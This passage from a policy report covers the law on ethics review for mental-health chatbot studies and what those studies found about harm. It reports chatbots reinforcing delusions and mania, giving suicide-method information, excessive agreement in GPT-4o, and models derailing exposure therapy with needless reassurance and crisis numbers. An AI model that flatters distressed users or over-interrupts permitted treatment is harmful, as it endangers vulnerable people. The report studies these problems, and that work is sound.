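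Another example is closer to a companion chatbot. Students use a simulated dating app on which a member of the research team, posing as a possible date, eventually rejects them. Although the students know that the researchers are withholding something, the committee refuses the exemption because the study is designed to make them feel rejected and many would react with shame or humiliation.

On this reading, a study could be exempt if each healthy adult has one 20-minute conversation with a chatbot about a bad day at work, but not if the conversations continue daily for a month, even if they are pleasant. A single conversation would also not qualify if the researchers had instructed the chatbot to agree with the user's suspicions about a colleague, because they would then expect some participants to feel worse or become more suspicious. The exemption rarely fits studies of whether conversation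 does harm, because it suits studies that assume conversation is harmless.

Many experiments would be uninformative if participants knew that their chatbot was designed to flatter them. But the exemption also limits deception. Researchers may mislead participants about a study's purpose only if participants agree to take part after being told that they will be unaware of the purpose or misled about it.

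A study that loses the exemption can still go ahead. An IRB can review many minimal-risk studies by an expedited procedure, in which one or two experienced members decide instead of the whole committee. Researchers can argue that using an ordinary chatbot for a few weeks is no riskier than daily life, since so many people already use one. That argument is reasonable for healthy adults but much weaker for people with a history of psychosis, because a chatbot could be risky for them in daily life too.

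### Reusing conversations that already exist

The other useful exemption covers secondary research, in which researchers reuse information collected for a different purpose. A study can qualify if it uses only publicly available data, or if the researchers record the information so that nobody can readily identify the people in it and don't contact them or try to identify them. The exemption can also cover research on medical records that health privacy law already protects, and on certain government data.

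Chat logs are harder to anonymize than test scores. People mention their employer, their town or an ex-husband's name in their messages, and removing the account name doesn't remove these details. A researcher might need software to strip them out before reading the text.

The rule against contacting subjects matters more for evidence of harm. A researcher who relies on this exemption may find a conversation in which someone plans to kill themselves, but may not ask that person what happened next. Researchers can therefore count worrying conversations easily, but connecting them with outcomes is nearly impossible. The exemption can cover children, unlike the one for benign interventions, so it is easier to study how teenagers talk to chatbots than to run an experiment with teenagers.

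### Four studies

For any chatbot study in the United States, researchers can work through four questions:

1. Does the study test whether a product is safe or effective for a medical purpose? If so, the FDA's rules on consent and IRBs apply, and a significant risk means an IDE as well.
2. Does federal involvement or the institution's own policy bring the study under the Common Rule?
3. If so, does an exemption fit the whole study?
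4. Does a state law require a review or ban the product?

When a university tests a therapy chatbot on adults with depression, as Jacobson's team did with Therabot, the purpose is medical, so the FDA's rules apply. The university proposes a risk category, and its IRB confirms or rejects it. Treating major depression is important, and a missed suicidal crisis is a serious risk, so the case for an IDE is strong unless people supervise the conversations closely. The study doesn't qualify for the Common Rule's exemptions, because the one for benign interventions requires them to be brief and this treatment lasts weeks. The FDA's regulations have no such exemption.

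Suppose a university assigns healthy adults to use a general-purpose chatbot for four weeks, or not to use it, and measures their loneliness. Loneliness is not a disease, and the researchers don't offer the chatbot as a treatment, so the FDA's rules probably don't apply. The Common Rule would apply if the study had federal funding or if university policy required it. Four weeks is too long for the exemption, so the study would then need an IRB review, probably an expedited one. If the researchers measured diagnosed depression instead, they would not necessarily be testing a device, because measuring whether a product causes an illness is different from offering it as a treatment. An IRB might still ask them to explain the difference.

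A company that makes companion chatbots might randomly assign a million users to a warm or a more reserved personality and record how often they come back. If the company's claims don't make the chatbot a medical device and the study has no federal funding, no federal rule requires anyone outside the company to review the plan. Maryland's or Virginia's law might apply if the test counts as research there, but the company would say that it is only improving its product. The users may include teenagers and people who have come to depend on the chatbot, but the company doesn't have to identify them. If a university ran the same experiment, its IRB would ask whom a sudden change in personality might hurt and what the researchers would do about it.

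In the last case, researchers analyse chat logs that users have donated. No FDA rule applies if the chatbot is not a device. The ethics requirements depend on how the researchers got the logs. If another group collected them and removed everything identifying, the analysis is either exempt or doesn't count as research on people. Researchers who recruited the donors themselves have had contact with them, so neither applies, and they will probably need consent and an expedited review. Having asked for consent, they can also ask donors about their symptoms, and ask again six months later.

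### When a state bans the product itself

State limits on AI therapy are a separate obstacle that an IRB cannot remove. The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* is the ban that Slingshot complained about. It bars anyone from offering therapy to the public through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it, and it bars those professionals from letting AI communicate therapeutically with clients. It exempts religious counselling, peer support and self-help materials, but not research. A university in Chicago that recruited members of the public for the depression trial could therefore be breaking the law even with IRB approval and an IDE.

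A bill from the Illinois General Assembly would add a limited exemption for genuine clinical research. Its findings state that research exemptions with safeguards can advance knowledge without weakening consumer protection.

Nevada's ban took effect on 1 July 2025. Wilson Sonsini's *Nevada Passes Law Limiting AI Use for Mental and Behavioral Healthcare* (2025) explains that the law prohibits offering AI systems designed to provide services that would count as professional mental health care, and claiming that a system can provide such care. The law itself, *AB406* (Nevada Legislature, 2025), also restricts how licensed providers may use AI, and appears to contain no exception for research. Utah regulates mental health chatbots without banning them, so a trial there needs no exemption. But Utah's limits on sharing users' health information could make it harder for a company to pass identifiable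 conversations to a university.

Of the four cases, these bans affect only the depression trial. The loneliness study, the companion test and the log analysis don't offer therapy, so they could go ahead in Chicago or Las Vegas.

### The European Union and the United Kingdom

In the EU, a company that wants to run a clinical investigation to support a medical device's certification must apply to the national authority and obtain an ethics committee's opinion. For a class III device, the authority must also authorise the study before it starts. A therapy chatbot that treats depression without a clinician could need this authorisation. Studies of chatbots that aren't devices fall under national research law, which varies by country, and university policy. The companion company would usually need its users' explicit consent to use their health data, but getting consent doesn't require anyone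 independent to judge whether the experiment could hurt them.

In Great Britain, a maker must notify the MHRA before testing a device that lacks the required safety marking, and an ethics committee must review the study. Research on NHS patients also needs ethics review, and universities require it for their own studies. A private company that tests a companion chatbot on the general public can fall outside these rules and the equivalent US rules.

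### Facebook's experiment

For one week in January 2012, Facebook changed what 689,003 people saw in their news feeds. Its software labelled a post positive or negative if it contained at least one word from a list. It left out some of friends' positive posts for one group of users and some of their negative posts for another. Each of these posts had a 10% to 90% chance of being left out, depending on the user. For comparison groups, the software left out a similar proportion of posts at random.

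People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand in their own posts, and about four more negative words per ten thousand. Adam Kramer of Facebook published the results in 2014 in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) with Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock, who were both at Cornell University during the study. They wrote that users had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's Data Use Policy when they opened their accounts.

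Cornell's IRB decided that the project did not fall under its programme, because Facebook had conducted the experiment for internal purposes. Susan Fiske, who edited the paper, said the researchers had described the data to the journal as a "pre-existing dataset", according to a report in *The Atlantic* that Retraction Watch quotes. Yet the paper credits all three researchers, including the two Cornell academics, with designing the study.

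After an outcry, the journal's editor-in-chief, Verma, published an *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* but did not retract the paper. Verma accepted that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the Common Rule, but was concerned that it might not have fully respected the principles of informed consent and allowing participants to opt out.

James Grimmelmann and Leslie Meltzer Henry, two law professors at the University of Maryland, thought that Facebook had broken the law. University of Maryland, Baltimore's *Was Facebook's Secret Experiment Illegal?* reports that they wrote to the state's attorney general about Facebook and the dating site OkCupid, which had removed users' photos for a day to see how they would react. Both companies denied wrongdoing. In *The Law and Ethics of Experiments on Social Media Users*, Grimmelmann (2015) argues more broadly that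 scientific experiments on users without consent or institutional oversight raise serious legal and ethical problems.

Techdirt's *Law Professor Claims Any Internet Company 'Research' On Users Without Review Board* objects that Facebook wanted to improve its service, not to contribute to general knowledge. If Grimmelmann were right, the article argues, a website that tried out two headlines or a company that ran a taste test would need an IRB. This argument is persuasive for headlines but less so for Facebook, whose employee published a general claim about human emotion in a scientific journal. A chatbot company that published an experiment on loneliness would be in a similar position, and no court appears to have settled the question.

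The Facebook experiment was large enough to provide evidence about rare harm. Each condition had about 155,000 people who posted during the week, roughly twice the 78,000 per group needed to detect a rise in a harm from 1 to 1.5 in 1,000. But the researchers counted only the words in posts. They reported no screening for depression and no check on whether anyone became ill.

### Koko's experiment

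Koko is a free service where people who are struggling get support from other users. In October 2022 it let the people writing replies use OpenAI's language model GPT-3 to draft them, and they could edit, send or reject each draft. The test involved about 4,000 people and produced some 30,000 messages, according to Gizmodo's *A Mental Health App Tested ChatGPT on Its Users*. Recipients rated the AI-assisted messages higher than those people wrote alone, and response times fell by half. Koko's co-founder, Rob Morris, ended the test after a few days because the messages felt "kind of sterile".

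Morris described the test on Twitter in January 2023 and wrote that it had stopped working once people learned a machine had helped write the messages. Many readers concluded that Koko had deceived its users. Morris then said that by "people" he had meant his own team. He said that users had learned about the AI when they joined, and that each message carried a note that its writer had collaborated with Koko Bot. Even if that is right, recipients would learn less from a label on a message than from a consent form, which would describe the possible risks and let them refuse beforehand.

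No IRB reviewed the test. Canadian Healthcare Technology reported that Morris considered it exempt because it added no risk, deceived no one and used no identifiable data. These reasons resemble the conditions of the exemption for benign interventions, but they omit the requirements that participants be adults and agree in advance. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, more than two million people had used Koko's support services, most of them adolescents, so the test is unlikely to have qualified unless Koko kept minors out of it. More likely, the Common Rule did not apply to Koko at all, which is different from being exempt under it. The federal office that oversees the rule also advises institutions not to let researchers decide whether their own studies are exempt.

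Koko had earlier run an experiment with a Stony Brook University professor on people at greater risk. According to a news report reproduced on downes.ca, an algorithm searched partner platforms such as Tumblr for language that suggested a crisis and sent the people who had used it to Koko. There they saw terms of service stating that researchers might use their data. A chatbot asked what they were struggling with, and Koko randomly assigned those who seemed to be at risk to different responses. As at Facebook, users agreed through terms that few people read, and some of Koko's users may have been suicidal at the time.

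The October test was also large enough to provide evidence about safety. If Koko had followed up all 4,000 people and found that none had come to serious harm, the rule of three would put the true rate below about 1 in 1,300. Instead, Koko reported ratings and response times. A person in crisis may well rate a kind message highly and still be in danger an hour later.

### Does review slow harm research or protect people?

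In *United in Big Data?*, a 2023 study of scholars who work with corporate data, many respondents said that they faced more restrictive regulation than private firms, and worried that nobody oversees corporate research. The rules do cause some delay. A researcher who suspects that a chatbot reinforces delusions can't use the exemption for benign interventions, may need an IDE if the study has a medical purpose, and will have to persuade an IRB to let the study include the vulnerable people for whom the answer matters most.

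The formal requirements are lighter than the complaint suggests. Many log analyses are exempt, a nonsignificant-risk device study needs no application to the FDA, and the agency usually takes a month to decide on an IDE. Writing the protocol, arranging for clinicians to help participants in crisis and negotiating with an IRB that has never seen a chatbot study probably take far longer. Nobody seems to have counted the studies that researchers abandoned or weakened for these reasons, so the amount of evidence lost is unknown.

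The practical argument that companies and others make against wider review is a good reason not to review every change to a chatbot's menu, but it doesn't justify leaving out an experiment on people whom an algorithm has picked out because they seem suicidal. *The Facebook study and the Common Rule* notes that President Clinton and a federal advisory committee on radiation experiments, among others, wanted protection to cover more research. The prevailing view has been that applying the Common Rule to all research on people would be cumbersome and hard to enforce, especially as most of the extra studies would be low-risk and closer to surveys or quality improvement.

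Psychiatrists and ethicists made that point about Koko. Torous told Gizmodo that people who seek mental health support are a vulnerable population "we don't want to skimp on protecting". He also said that digital mental health companies tend not to publish their failed experiments, so others can't learn from them. The bioethicist Art Caplan warned in *Hidden Use of ChatGPT in Online Mental Health Counseling Raises Ethical Concerns* that conduct like Koko's would set back the use of AI in mental health. Morris conceded that whether such work should go through an IRB is an important question for the industry.

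On the present evidence, the lack of protection is the more serious problem. If review were the main obstacle to research on harm, companies that don't need it should have done more of that research. Facebook and Koko both had thousands of participants and didn't need IRB approval, and neither reported what happened to people who got worse. An IRB would have asked who might be hurt and how the researchers would know, and to answer, the researchers would have had to measure harm. Facebook could also have paid a private IRB to oversee its study, as a reader who worked for one pointed out on Retraction Watch.

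## What have studies of chatbots found about harm so far?

Facebook and Koko had enough users to look for harm but measured other things. Since 2025, several research groups have looked for harm directly, usually with far fewer people. Their best-supported finding is that regular ChatGPT users became slightly less lonely when they gave up AI assistants for two weeks. The evidence that chatbots worsen psychosis comes from a few dozen patients' health records, and nobody has established whether chatbots raise or lower the risk of suicide.

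Most researchers who test chatbots for mental health don't check for harm. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (Suhas, Sherrill and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 114 studies in which people used such tools. Only 18% had a procedure for detecting acute risks such as self-harm, and only 16% checked the software's replies for harmful content. Another review it cites found that half of the studies of rule-based chatbots tested clinical efficacy, compared with 16% of the studies of chatbots that run on language models.

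### A therapy chatbot with researchers watching

The study closest to a device maker's trial came from Dartmouth College, where Jacobson's team built the chatbot Therabot. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau used advertisements on Meta's platforms to recruit 210 adults with major depression, generalised anxiety disorder or a high risk of an eating disorder. They gave 106 participants Therabot for four weeks and put the other 104 on a waiting list. Because the trial tested a treatment, it came under the FDA's rules on consent and ethics review.

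Among Therabot's users, symptoms of depression fell by 51% on average, anxiety by 31% and concerns related to eating disorders by 19%, according to Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026). These percentages compare users with their own earlier scores, so they include any improvement that would have happened over time anyway. Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025) reports that Therabot's users did better on all three than people on a waiting list, a comparison that accounts for improvement over time.

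The researchers also checked conversations during the trial. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) describes this supervision and the prompts that Therabot showed to people in crisis. According to Crisis Now, these users could keep talking to Therabot while it tried to help. Staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns and 13 times to correct something Therabot had written.

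That makes 28 interventions among 106 people, or about one for every four users, although some users may have needed several. This is the most useful safety figure from the trial, but it is hard to interpret. It measures how often experts thought a person needed to step in, not what would have happened if nobody had been watching, as is the case for nearly everyone who talks to a chatbot at home. When staff correct a bad reply, they protect the participant but can't learn whether the reply would have hurt anyone. The trial therefore tested Therabot under the supervision of a research team, and the researchers warn that generative AI can be dangerous to people in a crisis if no clinician oversees it.

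The trial was also too small to reliably detect rare harms. If Therabot caused a crisis in 1 in 1,000 users, the chance of seeing at least one among 106 people would be only about 10%.

The number of interventions a study reports depends heavily on who decides when one is needed. *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot* describes a pilot of another chatbot in which 8% of participants set off an automatic safety alert. Staff reviewed every alert within two hours and found that nobody met their criteria for contacting the person. The Therabot study had different participants and criteria, so this result doesn't show that the chatbot is safer than Therabot.

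Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, randomly assigned 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, ChatGPT or questionnaires alone. Unlike the Therabot trial, this trial can show whether a purpose-built product does better than what people already have on their phones. But each group had only about 60 people, so a harm that no one in a group experienced could still affect 5% of users. Makers' own trials often have other aims. For example, McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues (2026), in *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI*, tested whether Limbic's software keeps patients engaged with CBT.

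A chatbot could also do harm by being too cautious. Suhas and colleagues gave four language models 250 scenarios from prolonged exposure, a treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder in which patients deliberately revisit the memory of the trauma in their imagination. The models tended to interrupt the exercise by calming the patient down, offering false reassurance or adding crisis phone numbers, all of which undermine the treatment. In the most severe scenarios, three of the four models scored between 0.22 and 0.33 out of 1 for therapeutic appropriateness. Other language models did the scoring and no patients took part, so the study assessed the replies, not their effect on anyone's health. Still, it suggests that a trial should measure the effects of a chatbot's safeguards as well as its mistakes.

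### Four weeks with ChatGPT

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab studied ordinary users instead of patients. For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or whatever they chose. Participants filled in questionnaires on loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use, meaning compulsive use that damages other parts of life. An IRB approved the study, and device law probably didn't apply.

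Across the groups, participants ended the month very slightly less lonely and socialising slightly less with real people. We can't learn much about ChatGPT from either change, because everyone in the study used it. Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could explain both.

The result that attracted concern was that people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day were lonelier at the end, saw other people less, and scored higher on dependence and problematic use. But the researchers did not assign the amount of time. Participants used ChatGPT for 5.3 minutes a day on average, and the heaviest user spent 28 minutes. Lonely people may choose to talk for longer, so heavy use could be a sign of loneliness rather than its cause. Fang and colleagues reduced this problem by adjusting for how lonely people were at the start, but that doesn't account for later events, such as a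 breakup in the second week that makes someone both lonelier and more talkative.

The researchers did assign voice and topic, but these made only small differences. At typical levels of use, people with either voice ended up a little less lonely and less dependent than people who typed, and this advantage shrank or disappeared among heavier users. Conversations on personal topics left people slightly lonelier but less dependent than conversations on topics of their choice. The researchers adjusted these comparisons for time spent, which is a weakness because the expressive voice led people to talk for longer, 6.2 minutes a day against 4.4 for text. Adjusting for something that the assigned condition has changed can hide part of its effect or create a false one.

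An experiment can avoid some of this by assigning the dose. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports one that altered a model's internal activity to strengthen or weaken its relationship-seeking behavior toward the user in small steps, much as pharmacologists test a drug at several strengths.

Dependence was low at the start of the OpenAI–MIT trial, at 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5, and 72% of participants had never used a companion chatbot. Those who had used one tended to score higher on dependence and problematic use at the end. The trial therefore provides the least information about the people most likely to have problems with dependence.

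### Two weeks without AI

A trial that gives people a chatbot can only show what happens to new users or to people who use it more than usual. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead used software to block more than thirty AI assistants for 625 Americans who already used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. The block lasted 14 days in one group and one day in the other.

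Loneliness fell by about 0.1 standard deviations more in the group that went without AI for two weeks than in the control group. That would move an average participant from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. The group without AI also met more people in person and felt more supported, but their emotional state and wider psychological well-being did not change significantly compared with the control group. Two weeks after they could use AI again, they were still less lonely than the control group. This later result is weaker because 76% of the two-week group answered the final survey, compared with 66% of the control group, and those who dropped out may have felt differently.

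The participants mostly used ChatGPT for practical tasks, and only 3.2% of their conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. Some wrote that during the two weeks they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues questions they would normally have put to an AI. If that explains the result, the loneliness came from replacing small everyday contacts with AI and had little to do with emotional conversation. Device law would have trouble addressing such a harm, because companies don't sell a chatbot's help with practical tasks as medical treatment.

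Participants knew which group they were in, and people who expect a break from technology to help them may report that it did. Everyone had agreed in advance to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably kept out the most attached users. The findings differ from those of the OpenAI–MIT trial on one point. People who had held an account for longer benefited more from stopping, but the amount of time people usually spent with AI made no difference.

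A different kind of product, the AI well-being app Flourish, had the opposite effect on loneliness. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a randomised trial of the app at several universities. Over six weeks, students with the app felt more positive emotion than students without it. Both groups became less lonely over the semester, but loneliness fell faster among students with the app.

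### A year with a companion chatbot

None of these trials lasted longer than a few weeks. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the companion chatbot service Character.AI, then surveyed 439 of them again about 12 months later. People who used chatbots intensively at the start tended to keep doing so, and over time they used them more for companionship and confided in them more. Those who were more engaged at the second survey spent less time with other people in person and reported lower well-being.

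Heavier use was linked, through less human contact, to well-being about 0.02 standard deviations lower, which is a tiny difference. Engagement at the start of the year did not directly predict well-being at the end. The researchers measured well-being, time with other people and later engagement in the same survey, so they can't tell which changed first. Someone might become depressed first, then withdraw from friends and turn to a chatbot. The study also lost 63% of its original participants, and people who became very unwell, or who recovered and lost interest, might have been less likely to answer a second survey.

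US adults who use generative AI every day report more depressive symptoms, according to Harvard Kennedy School's summary of a January 2026 paper in *JAMA Network Open*. Here too, the depressive symptoms may lead to the AI use rather than result from it. The link is a good reason to investigate, but a regulator can't tell from it whether AI made anyone depressed.

### What Slingshot measured

Slingshot AI has published more about its users than most makers of well-being apps. In *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health*, Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025) followed 299 American users of the company's app, Ash, who had at least moderate symptoms of depression or anxiety. The team includes Slingshot staff, a psychiatry researcher at New York University, and Patricia Arean, who proposed at the FDA's November 2025 meeting that chatbots be tested in stages.

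The study's legal position is unusual. Slingshot collected the data as part of its routine quality assurance, users agreed to share them, and NYU's IRB approved the study, so the project had an ethics review that the company might not otherwise have needed. Yet the study looks much like a test of a treatment, though Slingshot says that Ash isn't designed to treat disorders. It included only people who scored 10 or more on a depression or anxiety questionnaire and reported how far their scores fell.

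Scores for depression and anxiety fell substantially by the tenth week and were still lower at 12 months. The study had no control group, so nobody can tell how much of the fall was due to Ash. Only 35% of participants opened the app at all in the second half of the year, so the 12-month scores are also weak evidence about the effects of a year of use. Slingshot's slides for the FDA's advisers gave the shares of users who became less lonely or better connected. In the paper, the researchers also classed 57% of participants as non-responding.

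Hull and colleagues do report harm. Between the start and the sixth week, depression scores worsened for 5 of 217 people and anxiety scores for 4 of 217. They describe these rates as far lower than those reported in other research for people on waiting lists. But 82 of the 299 participants had no score at six weeks. If none of those 82 had deteriorated, 1.7% of all participants would have become more depressed, and if all of them had, 29% would have. The true share is probably much nearer 1.7%, but people who feel worse do have a reason to stop answering. The study also included only people who completed at least one follow-up questionnaire, so it would miss anyone who tried Ash, had a bad experience and left at once.

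The check on Ash's crisis detection is the most detailed that any maker has published for a chatbot of this type. Software flagged 76 of 7,493 sessions, and clinicians agreed that Ash had escalated all of them correctly. The team also examined a random sample of 1,200 sessions and found no missed crises. By the rule of three, up to 0.25% of sessions could still contain one. That would be about 19 of the unflagged sessions, so the software could have missed as many as one crisis in five. Hull and colleagues also cite an audit of 20,000 conversations that found no missed escalations in conversations about suicide. If crises were about as common there, and the auditors recognised them all, the miss rate would be below 2%. A correct escalation means that the app pointed someone towards help, and we don't know how many of these people got it.

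Slingshot excluded anyone who reported a psychotic disorder, a severe substance use disorder or active suicidal thoughts serious enough to call for immediate referral, so the study left out the people most likely to have a crisis.

Two further studies of Ash, with larger or different samples, also can't show whether the app caused the outcomes they report. Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues (2026), in *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI*, followed 1,284 new users for four weeks without a control group. They asked about grandiosity, an inflated view of oneself, which is worth measuring if a chatbot's flattery can feed mania. *Healthcare Utilization, Chronic Condition Management, and Workplace Functioning Among Users* (2026) compares active users with people who registered but did not use the app. Active users reported better health and better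 functioning at work, but the people who never used the app may already have been struggling more. According to the paper, its results can't support a causal reading.

### What OpenAI's weekly shares leave out

OpenAI's estimates from October 2025 cover far more people than any of these studies. With 800 million weekly users, its estimate that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania amounts to 560,000 people. That figure doesn't measure how many people ChatGPT has harmed, but the fact that many people have psychotic or manic episodes anyway isn't a reason to dismiss it.

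Suppose that 0.05% of a comparable group of people who never use ChatGPT would show such signs in a given week, compared with 0.07% of users. The excess among users would be 0.02 percentage points, or 160,000 people. ChatGPT might have caused that excess, or people in the early stages of an episode might be more inclined to talk to it. If the rate among non-users were also 0.07%, there would be no excess. OpenAI cannot find the comparison rate in its own logs, because its detector works on conversations and people who don't use ChatGPT have none.

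A weekly share also doesn't show how many people are affected over a longer period. If the same 560,000 people showed signs every week, the total for the year would also be 560,000, which would suggest long illnesses that people bring to ChatGPT. If they were different people every week, the total would be about 29 million, which would suggest many brief episodes or false alarms. OpenAI acknowledges that it must tolerate some false alarms from its detector to catch enough real cases.

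Most of what OpenAI published in October concerns ChatGPT's replies. The August 2025 version of GPT-5, which was the default model before the October update, met OpenAI's standard in 27% of more than 1,000 difficult conversations involving psychosis, mania and similar problems. The October version met it in 92%. For suicide and self-harm the figure rose from 77% to 91%, and for emotional reliance from 50% to 97%. OpenAI chose conversations that its models were likely to get wrong, so these are not failure rates in ordinary use.

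OpenAI estimates that the update reduced such replies in real conversations by 65% to 80%. This is good evidence that the product improved, but it doesn't measure users' health. The company did not say whether the share of users who showed signs of psychosis or suicidal planning fell afterwards.

### Psychiatric records

Hospitals have the opposite kind of information. They know who became ill, and usually not what the person had been typing.

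Søren Dinesen Østergaard's group in Denmark searched more than 10 million clinical notes on 53,974 patients who had contact with one region's psychiatric services between September 2022 and June 2025. They looked for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and twenty alternative spellings, and found them in notes on 126 patients. Two researchers independently read these notes and judged that chatbot use might have harmed 38 of the patients. Delusions were the main problem for 11, suicidal thoughts or self-harm for 6 and eating disorders for 5. Other notes described chatbots that reinforced mania, helped patients restrict calories or gave them information on suicide methods. Notes on 32 patients described uses that seemed constructive, such as learning about symptoms or easing loneliness.

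Danish law made this study easy to carry out. The region's legal office waived the requirement for patients' consent, and Denmark exempts studies that use only health records from ethics review.

The group says that these cases don't prove that chatbots caused harm, and that the count is not a rate. The clinicians had not systematically asked patients about chatbots. Only 0.2% of patients had a chatbot mentioned in their notes, although Pew found that one in ten US adults use chatbots for emotional support. Even allowing for differences in country and year, the records must have missed most of the use. In Aarhus University's *New research*, Østergaard calls the 38 cases the tip of the iceberg and says he is not impressed by the trials of therapy chatbots so far. He may be right that there are many more cases, but the records would have missed harmless use as well as harmful use, so we can't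 tell from them which is more common.

Clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee carried out a larger search after they noticed more patients arriving with delusions about AI. Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) reports that they classified 28 of the 215,712 people who received mental health care there between December 2022 and April 2026 (0.013%) as having "AI psychosis", meaning psychosis linked to their use of a chatbot. Another 28 patients had delusions about AI but no record of chatbot use. *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting* also reports 17 patients with psychosis whose interactions with AI seemed neutral.

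In 64% of the 28 cases, the chatbot appeared to have worsened symptoms the person already had, and it rarely seemed to have started them. This fits the feedback loop that Dohnány and colleagues proposed. Patients in their first psychotic episode made up 61% of the AI psychosis group and 29% of the group with delusions about AI but no recorded use of it. Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, suggests that people at this stage are looking for explanations of what is happening to them. Age may also contribute, because first episodes often come in young adulthood and young adults use chatbots more.

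The timing also points to a possible link with GPT-4o, a model known for excessive agreement with users. Of the 28 cases, 24 came after OpenAI released it in May 2024. The months after the release make up a little over half of the study period, so about 16 cases would fall there if they were spread evenly. But ChatGPT also gained many users in those months, and clinicians heard far more about the problem and would have been more likely to record it. The raters used their own categories, which nobody has validated clinically, and all the patients came from one medical centre.

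Clinical notes leave out the conversation, but *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) quotes from one. The patient, a man in his 30s, came to an emergency department in a manic state after a week of increasingly disturbed behaviour. In the excerpts, the chatbot supports his delusions and contradicts medical advice. The case shows how a chatbot could plausibly undermine doctors' advice to a patient. It doesn't show that a chatbot can cause mania, because drugs had set off the episode.

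### Which gaps the law explains

The table applies the five requirements for a study of harm to the main studies.

| Study and legal footing | Count of users | Comparison group | Measured outcomes | Follow-up | People at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therabot trial (device trial at a university) | 106 | Yes, a waiting list | Yes | Weeks | Partly: patients, under supervision |
| OpenAI–MIT trial (joint academic and company study) | 981 | Only other ChatGPT users | Yes, by questionnaire | Four weeks | Few |
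| Two weeks without AI (academic trial) | 625 | Yes, one day without AI | Yes, by questionnaire | Five weeks | Few |
| Character.AI survey (academic) | 439 of 1,182 | Only lighter users | Yes, by questionnaire | 12 months | Partly: companion chatbot users |
| Ash study (company data, university ethics review) | 299 | No | Yes, by questionnaire | Up to 12 months, though most stopped using it | No |
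| OpenAI's estimates (company analysis) | Shares only | No | No, only signs in conversations | None | Yes |
| Danish records (no consent or ethics review needed) | Unknown | No | Partly, from notes | Nearly three years of notes | Yes |
| Vanderbilt records (hospital record study) | Unknown | Only other patients with psychosis | Partly, from notes | Over three years of notes | Yes |

The studies with good comparison groups are short and include few people at high risk, and those that include many such people have no suitable comparison group.

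Device law partly explains this, because it didn't require Slingshot, as the maker of a well-being app, to run a controlled trial. Slingshot could still have run one without breaking any rule, for example by asking a random half of its new users to wait six weeks for access. The obstacle was probably commercial, since a company that makes new customers wait will lose some of them. In the OpenAI–MIT trial, the researchers chose not to include a group without a chatbot.

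Research law has more influence over who takes part, since it gives sponsors a reason to exclude suicidal and psychotic people. But researchers would exclude many of them anyway, because including them means having clinicians on call day and night. The Danish study shows that the law can allow research on very ill patients when nobody intervenes in their care. The lack of information in the notes limited that study. Sheffield wants psychiatrists to ask patients regularly how much they use AI and what for, which would improve the records without any change in the law.

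Because of company secrecy, none of these studies links OpenAI's record of conversations to the diagnoses held by hospitals. Privacy law would require care, and usually consent, but it allows a company to ask users to take part. It also allows OpenAI to publish its weekly shares every month, so that outsiders could see whether they rise or fall when a new model comes out.

The size and length of a study depend mostly on money. Detecting a harm that rises from 1 to 2 in 1,000 takes about 47,000 people. If half of them gave up AI for two weeks at the $40 a week that Zhao and colleagues offered, the payments alone would total about $1.9 million. OpenAI could easily pay that, but it is a great deal of money for a psychology department. Two weeks is also too short to catch many psychotic episodes or suicide attempts. Paying people for six months would cost about $24 million, and many regular users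 would refuse to give up AI for that long.

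## Do sandboxes and pilots produce safety evidence?

A company has to pay for a trial before its product earns anything, which helps explain why trials of chatbots are small and short. In a regulatory sandbox, the company tests or sells its product under relaxed rules for a time and gives the regulator data in return. Revenue from ordinary use could then fund the study of the product's harms.

Existing schemes differ in which rules they relax, if any. The FDA's TEMPO pilot admits only medical devices and lets their makers sell them before the agency has authorised them. Schemes in Utah and the EU ease other laws, such as licensing rules for therapists or duties on AI developers, and may cover products that are not devices. Britain's AI Airlock is for devices, but it offers advice and supervised testing, not exemptions.

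A company in TEMPO must eventually apply to the FDA, so it needs data on patients' health. A company whose chatbot isn't a device never faces that review, so it has less reason to collect such data, and doing so might suggest that its product has a medical purpose.

### What TEMPO postpones

The FDA announced the TEMPO pilot in December 2025. *Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes (TEMPO) for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2025) sets out the terms. A maker asks the agency to state that it won't enforce certain requirements, which can include premarket authorisation, the IDE rules, and the rules on informed consent and IRBs. The FDA decides case by case and may ask for cautions on the label and for records like those a sponsor keeps during an investigational study.

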